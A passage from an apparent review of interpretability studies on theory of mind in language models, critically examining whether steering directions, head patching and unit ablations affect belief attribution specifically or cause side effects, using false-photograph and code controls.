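Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the model got both versions of a story right, and this share rose from 31% to 58% on forward belief. That increase does not rule out a bias either. Suppose the model's score for "oat" minus its score for "almond" is −1 when Noor misses the swap and −3 when she sees it, so it answers "almond" both times. An edit that adds 2 to both differences makes them +1 and −1, and both answers are then right. The model could already tell the two stories apart, and the edit only moved the point at which it switches answers.

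Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a preference for one answer from the ability to tell two cases apart, offers a rough check:

d′ = z(false-belief accuracy) + z(true-belief accuracy)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A pure preference for the outdated answer leaves d′ unchanged. For the combined direction, the accuracies in the table give these values:

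| Task | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| Forward action | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Backward belief | 0.57 | 0.13 |

With 100 stories per condition, the increase on forward belief could easily be chance. A pure bias that lowered accuracy on the controls by the same 10 points would have raised false-belief accuracy to about 57%, so it could account for most of the rise to 66%. On backward belief, the steered model was worse at telling the two cases apart. The calculation is approximate, partly because it counts unusable answers as wrong.

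The other two directions also fit this explanation. Steering towards "true for the protagonist" did not improve false-belief accuracy, while steering away from "true for the oracle" raised it from 33% to 49% on forward belief. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle signal overpowers the protagonist signal. Consistent with this, their best heads predicted the oracle's label with 98% accuracy and the protagonist's with only 78%. But if steering works by making the model less confident in the current state of the world, it might also change the model's answer to "What does the pitcher contain?", and that answer should stay the same.

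The combined direction seems to depend on more than the outdated state. Zhu and colleagues calculated which words in a story most influenced the activations along this direction. These were mainly the words for what the character wants and first does, the event that changes the situation, and whether the character notices it. A belief representation would need this information, but so would a signal that only marks an unnoticed change. Adding such a signal to every story would create the bias described above.

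### What the steered models wrote

For forward belief, Zhu and colleagues print in full the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On Mistral-7B, 33 false-belief answers became correct and 10 true-belief answers became incorrect, with no changes in the opposite direction.

In 13 of the 33 corrected answers, the unsteered model had described the belief correctly but chosen the wrong letter. In one story, monkeys damage a fisherman's net without his knowledge. The unsteered model wrote that he believes the net is strong, but paired this with the letter of the option in which it was damaged, and steering corrected only the letter. Steering therefore changed the beliefs the model attributes to characters less than the 33-point gain suggests.

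In six of the ten losses, the steered model stated the outdated belief. In the other four, it wrote a bare letter followed by stray text, and in three of those the letter was right. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the drop in true-belief accuracy to such invalid responses, which their grading program could not recognise. These responses should not be counted as errors about belief, but they are a separate side effect, since an edit to an attributed belief should not affect whether the model can follow the answer format.

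Steering also changed the remarks that Mistral-7B added to its answers. Without steering, it often commented on reality, for example that a canvas "is actually ruined", but with steering it often commented on time, with phrases such as "before the power outage". In one control story, a gardener sees the wind snap branches off his bonsai tree. The steered model wrote that he believes the tree has overgrown branches and added "(initially)", which would be correct if the question were about an earlier moment. The direction may partly work by moving the model's answer back in time. Asking what the character believes "now" would be one way to test this.

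In DeepSeek-7B, the other model in the study, steering mostly switched answers from option b to option a. The combined direction raised false-belief accuracy on forward belief from 47% to 74% and lowered true-belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions answered correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. Of the 59 answers that changed, 56 moved from option b to option a, while 48 moved towards the outdated belief. The option letters cannot explain the gain in Mistral-7B, because the right option was a in 18 of the corrected answers and b in 15.

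Answer letters also matter for the controls. Wherever Zhu and colleagues print both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story, the correct answer has the same letter in both, so a model that always picks the same letter gets both versions right or both wrong. Bortoletto and colleagues, who used the same forward belief stories for their steering tests, report results that fit this pattern. Pythia-12B scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both versions together, in all three tasks. After they steered its attention heads with the method of Zhu and colleagues, all nine scores were 54%. Most likely, the model picked the same letter regardless of the story, and the edit changed which letter it picked. In that case, the 10-point gain has nothing to do with belief.

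Something similar may have happened to Mistral-7B on backward belief. After steering in the combined direction, the share of stories in which it got both versions wrong rose from 3% to 36%. A preference for one answer letter could cause this, and so could unusable answers. A preference for the outdated belief could not, because a model that always chose that belief would get one version of every story right.

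### Edits that raise both scores

Bortoletto and colleagues found a different pattern with their own method, contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference between right and wrong belief statements. They computed the vectors from forward belief questions and used them on all three tasks, in 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after steering for two of the models:

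| Model and task | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat, forward belief | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, forward action | 78 → 80 | 51 → 71 | 38 → 54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, backward belief | 72 → 97 | 48 → 94 | 31 → 87 |
| Llama-2-70B, forward belief | 90 → 99 | 87 → 97 | 78 → 95 |
| Llama-2-70B, forward action | 93 → 94 | 52 → 80 | 48 → 73 |
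| Llama-2-70B, backward belief | 73 → 94 | 53 → 92 | 32 → 83 |

True-belief accuracy never falls here, but that may be because of how Bortoletto and colleagues chose the edits. Most columns come from different edits. For Llama-2-70B on forward belief, they used layer 16 for true beliefs, layer 19 for false beliefs and layer 18 for both versions, with varying strengths. A few scores for other models have a listed strength of zero, which means no edit. If they picked the best setting for each column and zero was among the options, no score could fall below the unedited model's, whatever side effects the edits had.

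The last column is more informative because it counts a story as correct only if the model answers both versions correctly under the same edit. Accuracy on each version must therefore be at least this high. For Llama-2-70B on forward belief, one edit reached at least 95% on both true and false beliefs, up from 90% and 87%. An edit that only made the model prefer the outdated answer could not raise both. On forward action, accuracy on true beliefs is only guaranteed to be at least 73%, so it could have fallen considerably from the original 93%. Smaller models could also have had such a loss, because the best single edit to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 got both versions of the forward belief stories right only 54% of the time.

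Because the vector comes from the contrast between right and wrong statements, it might encode "this statement fits the text" rather than anything about beliefs. Steering with it would then improve answers about true and false beliefs, but also answers to questions that aren't about beliefs, such as what the pitcher contains or which customer came first. A test that only checks whether those other answers get worse would miss this side effect.

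Bortoletto and colleagues ran one control task for steering, using the stories in which a musician starts to play and the milk stays the same. They concluded that steering does not harm performance on control tasks. However, the question in these stories is still what Noor believes, so the control does not test anything outside theory of mind. For all 12 models, the scores before and after steering are also identical to those in the forward belief column for true beliefs. Different stories would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the control adds little independent evidence. They also did not steer with random vectors, so we cannot tell how much of the gain is an on-target effect.

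*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B and tested it on 1,000 forward belief items. The results are even harder to interpret because all the items were false-belief stories, with no true-belief controls. Steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Even the steered model therefore chose the real state of the world more often than the character's belief.

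Because the model started below chance, anything that made its choices more random would also have raised its score. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so about 75 right answers became wrong. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to be among these 292 changes, accuracy would still have risen by about 10 points. The remaining 4 points or so could reflect better belief attribution or a preference for the outdated answer. Steering with a random vector of the same size would have shown the effect of disturbance alone, and true-belief items would have helped to detect a preference for the outdated answer.

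### Emotional processing as mediator or side effect

Chulo and Joshi mainly wanted to find out what else changes inside a steered model. They had Gemma-3-4B write 700 short first-person texts for each of 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion, and trained a linear probe to recognise each action. Then they counted the layers, from 10 to 20, in which each probe detected its action, with and without steering.

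Emotion perception increased the most, by 2.23 layers according to Chulo and Joshi's abstract and 1.73 according to their results section. Generating hypotheses rose by 1.63 layers, while questioning fell by 0.78 according to the abstract and 1.24 according to the results. The figures may differ because they took readings at three points. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding, rather than analytical reasoning, mediates the improvement on belief questions.

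Mediation would mean that steering increases emotional processing, which in turn changes the answers. The probe readings would look the same if steering affected emotional processing and the answers separately. They could even change without any emotional processing, because steering shifts the score of any probe whose direction is not orthogonal to the edit. With 45 probes, almost any vector would raise some scores and lower others, and later layers could pass the shift on.

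Chulo and Joshi measured emotion perception after the question, after the right answer and after the wrong answer, and it rose at all three points. This counts against mediation. If emotion perception were part of how the model arrives at the right belief, one might expect the increase to be tied to right answers. The result looks more like a general shift.

A direct test would steer the model as before but remove the change along the emotion directions. If the improvement disappeared, emotional processing would be a plausible mediator. If it stayed, the emotional shift would be a separate effect of steering. Even then, the shift would count as off-target only if it changed outputs that should stay the same, for example by making neutral story continuations more emotional. Chulo and Joshi did not examine continuations, so their probe readings are best treated as a hint about which side effects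 to test for.

### Tests beyond BigToM

Zhu and colleagues found a direction with BigToM and then tested it on ToMi, a benchmark of short stories. In one story, Owen moves a belt from a bathtub to an envelope after Evelyn has left the cellar. Steering with this direction raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, compared with 63.3% for random directions. Accuracy on all questions rose much less, from 66.0% to 67.9%. They do not break this figure down by type of question, so some of the other answers may have become worse.

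They also checked Mistral-7B on four general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | No edit | Random | Belief direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge of many subjects | 57.5 | 57.6 | 57.7 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 58.8 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 62.5 | 63.1 | 63.0 |

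This is good evidence that the edit did not damage the model in general. It also makes it less likely that the 30-point loss on backward belief came from an edit that was too strong. But none of the four benchmarks requires the model to follow a change in a story. Like the unrelated facts used in early tests of knowledge editing, they are too different from the target task to detect the most likely side effects, such as confusing an object's earlier state with its current one.

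*CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) is the only one of the four studies that rated the coherence of free text, but its edit is a learned change to the model's weights, with no single belief direction to add and no strength to vary. The researchers ran two copies of the same model. The first copy read a dialogue, such as a negotiation over food, water and firewood. The researchers transferred its activations at one layer to the second copy, which had to say what each negotiator believed, wanted or intended. They used errors in these answers to train small sets of added weights in the first copy's early layers, while keeping the second copy fixed. After training, the second copy used the improved activations to write the next line of the dialogue.

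Human judges scored the results from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B in negotiations, the score for reasoning about mental states rose from 0.165 to 0.485, and the score for coherence rose from 0.430 to 0.580. In persuasion dialogues, coherence rose from 0.520 to 0.805. When GPT-5.1 was the judge, coherence in persuasion rose much less, from 0.783 to 0.807, and a version with training across all layers scored higher, at 0.864.

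The scores are weaker evidence about specificity. Only replies with explicit phrases such as "You believe that..." could get full marks for mental-state reasoning, so a model could gain points by talking about minds more often. The coherence score covered contradictions of known facts, which are relevant to the tracking of objects and events, but it also covered relevance and logical flow. The training also used the same kinds of dialogue as the test. Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of learning about minds from that of learning about negotiations by training the same weights on a question such as which items each side had offered. They did not test the trained models on general benchmarks, or on false-belief stories with true-belief controls.

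### Questions that are still missing

Put together, the four studies cover only part of what a test of specificity needs:

| Outcome | Zhu et al. | Bortoletto et al. | Chulo and Joshi | CoSToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of characters who saw the change | yes | yes | no | no |
| What the character will do | yes | yes | no | no |
| General knowledge and grammar | yes | no | no | no |
| Coherence of free text | no | no | no | dialogue only |
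| Current state or place of an object | no | no | no | no |
| Earlier state or place of an object | no | no | no | no |
| Order of events | no | no | no | no |
| Continuation of a story | no | no | no | no |

"No" means the researchers report no separate result. ToMi's overall score and the coherence ratings may still reflect some of these abilities indirectly. The most useful missing question, and the easiest to add, is what the pitcher contains after an edit to Noor's control story. Even if that answer stayed "almond" while the answer about Noor changed, the direction could still push the model toward outdated answers whenever a question is about a character.

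## Outdated photographs and copied variables: tests without a mind

One way to find out whether a belief direction really concerns beliefs is to steer a model along it in a story that has the structure of a false-belief task but contains no belief. Psychologists already had such a story. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs an object, the object then moves, and the question is where it is in the photograph. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, designed it for preschool children and acted it out with puppets:

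| Step | False belief | False photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Something records the first location | Walter leaves his marbles on the bed and goes to wash his hands | Bert photographs Rubber Duckie on the bed |
| The object moves | His mother puts the marbles in the toybox | Ernie puts Rubber Duckie in the bathtub |
| Question | Where does Walter think his marbles are? | In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie? |
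| Right answer | on the bed | on the bed |

Young three-year-olds usually fail the false-belief task, which some psychologists attributed to a poor understanding of minds. If so, the same children should have found the photograph task easier, but they did not. Three- and four-year-olds both performed at chance on photographs, although the four-year-olds did well on beliefs. In a second experiment, 26 four-year-olds correctly said where the object had been when Bert took the picture and where it was now, yet they got only 72% of the photograph questions right, compared with 94% of the belief questions.

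The photograph task is a close match because both tasks require the child to remember an earlier state, link it to something that recorded it, and give it as the answer although the world has changed. *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2007) discusses an objection by the psychologist Josef Perner that the match is imperfect. Walter's belief is about where the marbles are now and is false, while the photograph correctly shows where the duck was earlier, so one can answer the photograph question by recalling the past and ignoring the present. An edit that merely made a language model favour earlier states would therefore change its answers about photographs too.

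### Evidence from children and brains

Psychologists disagree about whether people use the same abilities for both tasks. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, also found the two tasks equally hard on average, but children's scores on them were not substantially correlated, which suggests that the tasks draw on different abilities.

Sahin and colleagues summarize brain imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responded much more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Localizers for language models are based on the same contrast. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, disputes that the brain region is selective.

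Apperly and colleagues tested 11 patients with brain injuries using videos that required no language. In the belief version, a woman looks into two boxes and leaves, and a man swaps the boxes. She returns and marks the wrong one, so the patient has to point to the other. In the photograph version, she photographs the open boxes before the swap, and the patient sees the photograph afterwards. The photograph is a misleading clue about the present, so Perner's objection does not apply. Seven patients failed both tasks and four passed both.

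Three of the seven had damage to the left temporoparietal junction and did well on control videos that tested memory and the ability to point away from the indicated box. They therefore seem to have trouble reasoning about representations, whether mental or not. Apperly and colleagues note that this fits the imaging results if belief reasoning uses at least two processes, only one of which is also used for reasoning about photographs. They also could not rule out two separate injuries in neighbouring regions.

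### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues brought the comparison to language models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and added a third version in Python. A program creates a list `a`, makes a second list `b` from it, and then changes an element of `a`. If `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate copy and keeps the old value, like a character who missed the change. If `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` shows the new value. An earlier version of the study, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), compared only beliefs and photographs. Those stories share much of their wording, so heads that matter for both could be responding to a familiar kind of story. The Python version makes this explanation less likely.

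The researchers say that a representation has diverged if it no longer matches the current state of the world. To separate divergence from the answer itself, they patched heads between three kinds of prompt pair. In the food truck story, the pairs work as follows:

| What differs | Story the activation comes from | Story that receives it | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Elm) | towards Juniper |
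| Answer only | Alice misses the move from Juniper to Elm (answer: Juniper) | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | towards Juniper |
| Both | Alice misses the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Elm) | Alice sees the move from Elm to Juniper (answer: Juniper) | towards Elm |

The first pair is the most informative. Both stories have the answer "Elm", so a head that carries only the answer would change nothing, while a head that carries "outdated" should push the model towards "Juniper".

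Sahin and colleagues patched each of the model's 1,920 heads at the last token of the prompt, using roughly 130 to 200 pairs for each combination of story template and patching direction. The heads that responded to divergence were mostly in layers 29 to 35, while those that responded to the answer, which the researchers call retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. For pairs that differed in both respects, the sum of the two effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effect, and 0.99 in a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it.

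The next step was to compare the effects of the same heads across domains:

| Pairs differ in | Belief and photograph | Belief and code | Photograph and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Answer | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The divergence heads for beliefs matched the heads for code more closely than they matched the heads for photographs, though a Python program describes neither people nor events. The retrieval heads for beliefs and photographs were also very similar to those for a plain question about where an object is, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. Ablating retrieval heads should therefore disturb object tracking, a side effect one could have predicted from the patching results.

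### Steering belief answers with photographs and code

The same heads could still carry different signals in each domain. To test this, Sahin and colleagues selected 22 heads using belief prompts alone. They took the 32 heads with the strongest divergence effects and excluded those that were also among the 22 strongest for the answer. For each head and domain, they calculated the difference d between its average outputs on prompts without and with divergence. They then added the direction from a source domain S to the head's output z in a target domain T:

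z′ = z + α s ‖d_T‖ (d_S / ‖d_S‖)

The fraction is a unit vector in the source direction, and ‖d_T‖ rescales it to the size of the difference in the target domain. The sign s is +1 for prompts with divergence and −1 for the others, so α = 1 always pushes towards the opposite status. The outcome is the change in the logit difference (wrong answer minus right answer), minus the change caused by a random direction of equal length.

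On belief prompts, all three directions had large effects. For the other prompts, the table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the domain's own direction:

| Prompts | Photograph direction | Belief direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | +23.2 logits | +20.9 logits | +15.6 logits |
| Photograph | 100% | 68% | 23% |
| Code | 39% | 36% | 100% |

A shift of 20.9 logits multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one by about a billion. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the 22 heads, the effects stayed within 1 logit of zero, so the edits worked only when each head received its own direction.

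The researchers computed the belief direction from the same belief prompts they tested it on, which gave it an advantage. The photograph direction still had a larger effect on those prompts. The test therefore gave no sign that these heads carry information specific to minds that the model needs to answer questions about beliefs. The belief direction also changed the model's answers about what a photograph shows, which should stay the same if an edit affects only attributed beliefs.

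Transfer was weaker in other cases, so the three signals are not identical. The photograph direction had a larger effect than the belief direction in every domain, which would make sense if it were a cleaner estimate of a shared signal. A larger part of the code direction seems to be specific to code. The researchers rescaled each direction for its target, so the percentages compare directions rather than the effects of one fixed edit. An edit tuned on beliefs and applied to photographs without rescaling could have a side effect larger or smaller than 68%.

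### What the divergence signal might encode

Sahin and colleagues used programs to separate "outdated" from "first-mentioned", which always coincide in their stories. They varied the position of the queried element and the amount of unrelated text around it across 144 programs, and measured how much the heads' outputs differed between each pair. These differences had a correlation of 0.85 with whether `b` was a copy, and of at most 0.21 with any of three measures of the element's position.

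A further experiment separated the effect of the queried list being a copy from the effect of the queried element differing between the lists. If only the first element of `a` changes, for example, a copy still agrees with `a` on the second. The heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.28 with whether the list was a copy, after accounting for whether the element differed. Their correlation with whether the element differed, after accounting for whether the list was a copy, was only 0.02. If the same holds for stories, the signal might mark that Alice missed some change, whether or not it affects what the question is about. BigToM's control stories, in which Noor may fail to notice a musician while the milk stays the same, could test this.

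But in this second experiment, the outputs correlated more strongly with the position of the queried element (0.41) than with copying. The researchers therefore also patched heads between programs whose answers were at the same position. The effects were 89% to 99% as large as without this matching, so they don't depend on a difference in the answer's position. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may still carry some information about position or wording.

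### The dose sweep at layer 41

In another experiment, Sahin and colleagues edited the residual stream directly, at the last token after layer 41. They used half of the prompts to compute the mean difference in activations between false-belief stories and true-belief controls, then tested this direction on the other half, 225 prompts of each kind. Adding the direction to true-belief controls should make the model give the outdated location, and subtracting it from false-belief stories should make it give the current one.

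They tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 16. At a strength of 1, the edit moves the average true-belief activation to the average false-belief activation. They settled on 4, which goes well past that point, to balance the effect on answers with the stability of the output:

| Edit | Strength | Other location | Neither location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to true-belief controls | 4 | 31.1% | 3.6% |
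| Added to true-belief controls | 6 | 10.7% | 58.7% |
| Subtracted from false-belief stories | 4 | 5.3% | 0.4% |

Adding the direction was useful only in a narrow range of strengths. At a strength of 4, almost a third of the answers switched to the outdated location, the highest share at any strength tested. At 6, most answers were neither location, so the edit had damaged the model's ability to answer the question. A researcher who looked only at the falling accuracy would have mistaken this damage for a stronger effect on belief. Subtracting the direction from false-belief stories switched the most answers at a strength of 8, but 32.4% of answers at that strength were neither location.

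Control directions of the same length show how much of the effect at a strength of 4 came from the disturbance itself. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Direction | Subtracted from false-belief stories | Added to true-belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| False minus true belief | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| Random | 94.7 | 85.8 |
| Computed with shuffled labels | 92.0 | 78.2 |
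| From other heads in the same layers | 93.3 | 97.8 |

On true-belief controls, the belief edit lowered accuracy by 28.5 points and a random direction lowered it by 7.1, which leaves an on-target effect of 21.4 points. The direction with shuffled labels is a stricter control because it comes from the model's real activations but has no systematic relation to belief. It lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, about half as much as the belief edit. Against this control, the on-target effect is only 13.8 points.

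Adding the direction to false-belief stories lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 83.1%. The outdated location is already the right answer in these stories, so merely marking a belief as outdated should not have caused errors. At this strength, the edit evidently did something else as well.

### Large shifts in logits, few changed answers

On false-belief stories, subtracting the direction shifted the logits towards the current location by an average of 13.5, but accuracy fell by less than 3 points, about as much as with a random direction. On true-belief controls, an average shift of only 5.4 logits lowered accuracy by 28.5 points.

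The difference depends on how far ahead the right answer was before the edit. A shift of 13.5 logits doesn't change the answer if the right one leads by 20, but a shift of 5.4 does if it leads by only 4. The results imply that the lead was usually much larger in the false-belief stories. We also can't tell from the 20.9 logits in the head-steering experiment how many answers changed.

Comparisons of target and control questions should therefore use the same measure for both. An edit that shifts belief answers by 13 logits and doesn't change the top answers to control questions looks highly specific, even though it may have changed hardly any of the top answers to belief questions either.

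Sahin and colleagues also examined how the edit affected the 26 retrieval heads in layers 42 to 46. On true-belief controls, these heads attended more to the current location before the edit and more to the old one after it. The researchers then kept the edit but restored the heads' original queries, the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to. This reversed 58% of the logit shift on true-belief controls and 21% on false-belief stories, compared with 7% and 5% for other heads in the same layers. The direction therefore partly controls which location the model retrieves, but much of its effect does not depend on these heads' queries, and that part could also cause side effects.

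### Why the control prompts should be close to the target

Sahin and colleagues checked for side effects on two sets of 225 prompts that didn't involve beliefs. The first set covered factual questions, arithmetic, language and code. Adding the direction at a strength of 4 left the most probable next token unchanged on 98.7% of these prompts, and subtracting it left the token unchanged on 91.1%. The second set consisted of plain questions about locations, and adding the direction lowered the average probability of the right answer on these from 0.900 to 0.634.

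Sums and factual questions usually have no earlier value that competes with a current one, so a signal that selects between the two has little effect on them. Testing only the first set would therefore have made the edit look almost free of side effects. The general benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' study, such as MMLU, have the same weakness. Location questions, however, use many of the same retrieval heads as belief questions.

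Part of the contrast comes from the different measures. A right answer whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.63 is still the most probable token, so a check of top tokens would show no change. The KL divergence, which Sahin and colleagues also plot for both sets, is a fairer comparison because it reflects changes in every probability.

They report no control direction for the location questions, so it is unclear how much of the fall goes beyond general disturbance. It would also help to know where the lost probability went. If most of it went to an earlier location, the edit affects outdated information in general. If it spread over unrelated words, the edit was probably too strong. A lower dose might fix the second problem but not the first.

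Although subtraction left the top token unchanged on 91.1% of the 225 general prompts, it changed outputs on these unrelated prompts at least as often as it had the intended effect on beliefs. It changed the top token on about 20 general prompts and switched only 12 of the 225 false-belief answers to the current location. Some of the 20 changes may be harmless, for example if two continuations were almost equally likely.

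### How lookbacks retrieve a belief

Besides selecting the old or the current value, the model has to work out which value belongs to which character and object. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

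They call the basic operation a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. A head's attention from token i to token j grows with the match between the query q_i and the key k_j, a vector computed from the earlier token:

A_ij ∝ exp(q_i·k_j / √d)

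Here d is the number of entries in each vector. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, so the two match and the head copies the payload to the later token. In Bob's story, this happens twice:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for characters and objects carry ordering IDs, which mark each as the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object.
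2. By layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" carries the IDs of Bob and the bottle, along with its own ID as the first drink.
3. The question brings the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the last token. They match the IDs stored at "beer", and the model retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to find the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

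Patching supports the distinction between the ID and the word. In one test, the answer to one story was "coffee", its second drink, and the answer to the other was "tea", its first drink. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the "tea" story into the "coffee" story at layers 34 to 52, the answer became "beer", the first drink in the "coffee" story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because the activation now contained the word itself.

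Nothing in these steps is specific to minds. They could also answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and Prakash and colleagues relate them to earlier work on entity tracking. Editing the ordering IDs should therefore affect answers to questions about objects as well as beliefs. The researchers did not ask questions about objects under their edits, so this prediction is untested.

A third lookback is a better candidate for a part that concerns minds. Some stories include a sentence about whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" if he can observe her and "unknown" if he can't. Prakash and colleagues found that this sentence carries a signal in layers 10 to 23, which they call a visibility ID. After layer 31, the signal's effect has reached the tokens of the question and answer. Between layers 23 and 31, patching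 worked only if they patched both the sentence and the later tokens, as one would expect if an address and a pointer have to match.

It is less clear what this lookback retrieves. When the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the model lost information it needed to answer. They suspect that the lookback retrieves the ID of the observed character, here Carla, which would let the model include what she did in Bob's beliefs. Even then, the lookback might be a general way to link two parts of a text. Testing the model on a matching story about which room a security camera records would show whether the same signal works without an observer who has beliefs.

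These stories also differ from the false-belief task, because Bob is either informed or ignorant and never holds an outdated belief. Prakash and colleagues therefore repeated some experiments on BigToM and found preliminary evidence of the same steps, but the information lay in different subspaces, or sets of directions, than in their own stories. An edit to a subspace found in one kind of story might therefore not work in another, and a lack of side effects on differently worded control questions could mean that the edit missed the relevant subspace.

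### Where a belief-specific part could remain

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal and the lookbacks work together. The signal would select the old or the current value, and a lookback would then retrieve it. But each story has only two locations, which makes it hard to distinguish a pointer from a simple bias in the retrieval heads. They propose using stories with three or more locations, or stories in which Alice and Bob have separate beliefs. Separate beliefs would also show whether steering changes one character's belief or marks everyone's beliefs as outdated.

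Their stories come from only three templates, each with a single change. They studied two models and ran the steering experiments only in Qwen. They also say their results do not rule out circuits that serve only beliefs.

Researchers could look for such circuits earlier in the text. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, where the model may already have reduced "Alice did not see the truck move" and "the photographer took the picture before the move" to the same signal. Prakash and colleagues found the visibility signal well before the last token, in the sentence about who can observe whom. If the model works out what a character saw using a process it does not use for photographs or code, patching at the last token would miss that process. Editing that earlier step might be more specific to belief than editing the divergence heads.

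## Removing units picked out by theory-of-mind localizers

Sahin and colleagues found their attention heads by patching them one at a time, which took hundreds of story pairs. Another approach takes less work. Researchers measure how every unit in a model responds to stories about beliefs and to control stories, set the units with the largest difference to zero, and test what the model can no longer do. If these units are used only for reasoning about beliefs, the model should get worse at false-belief tasks but still correctly answer questions about where the objects in a story are.

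### Units that respond to false beliefs

*Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) builds on earlier recordings from the human brain. In people doing a false-belief task, 49 of 212 neurons in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex fired differently for true and false beliefs. The researchers gave open language models stories very similar to those in the task. In one false-belief story, Charles leaves his wallet on the counter of a store, and it falls on the floor. They averaged each unit's activation over the question "Where will Charles look for his wallet?" and tested whether the average differed between true-belief and false-belief stories.

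In models with at least 12 billion parameters, an average of 3.9% of the units in the most responsive layer differed in their responses, compared with 0.6% in models with up to 7 billion. Falcon-40B had the most, with 6.3% in layer 25. A test at the 5% level can flag about 5% of units by chance, but fewer chance differences are expected here because the stories came in nearly identical pairs. The larger models also had significantly fewer responsive units when the researchers shuffled the words in each story, so some units did respond to the stories' content.

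That content might not be belief. In the true-belief version of Charles's story, nobody touches the wallet, so a unit that registers whether an object moved would also pass the test. Other pairs are better matched. In one, wind blows an apple off a tree in both versions, and only Ned's knowledge of it differs. The researchers also asked the models where the wallet was, but they recorded the units' activity only during questions about beliefs. The same units might respond just as much to questions about where the wallet actually is.

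Jamali and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on all the units of a layer to tell true-belief from false-belief stories. In the larger models, it classified 75% of new stories correctly. With shuffled words, accuracy fell to 55% on average. They present this analysis as a check for a causal relationship, but it was not a causal test because they never changed a unit.

### How a localizer selects units

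Neuroscientists have long used localizers to find brain regions, for example by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the method to language models and added the causal test. For theory of mind, it works as follows:

1. The model reads 10 false-belief stories and 10 false-photograph stories, in which a photograph, map or text shows an outdated state of the world.
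2. The researchers record every unit in the output of every layer and average its activation over all tokens of a story.
3. For each unit, they calculate how consistently its activation differs between the two sets.
4. They set the 1% of units with the highest scores to zero.
5. They test the model on a benchmark and compare the result with the intact model and with versions that have lost the same number of random units.

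The score in the third step is the statistic of Welch's t-test:

t = (x̄_B − x̄_P) / √(s_B²/n_B + s_P²/n_P)

Here x̄ is the unit's average activation over the belief stories (B) or the photograph stories (P), s² is the variance of its activation within the set, and n is the number of stories. A high t means the unit is reliably more active for belief stories, but the unit may still have little effect on the answers.

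Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units, so the method removes the top 1%, or about 1,310. A ranking always has a top 1%, even if no unit distinguishes the two sets of stories. By chance, about 6,500 units would pass a test at the 5% level, five times as many as the method removes. With only ten stories in each set, small imbalances in wording can also affect the ranking.

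Side effects are also likely because these units are entries of the residual stream, and different pieces of information probably share the same entries. Setting an entry to zero removes part of everything that earlier layers stored there.

The method can still find units that matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues first used it to compare 240 sentences with 240 strings of made-up words. Removing the top 1% of units from Mistral-7B lowered its score on a grammar benchmark from 80% to 33%, while removing random units left it at 79%. All ten models they tested showed a strong effect of this kind. But they note that a model without these units can't understand a prompt, so the damage extends beyond grammar to every task given in words.

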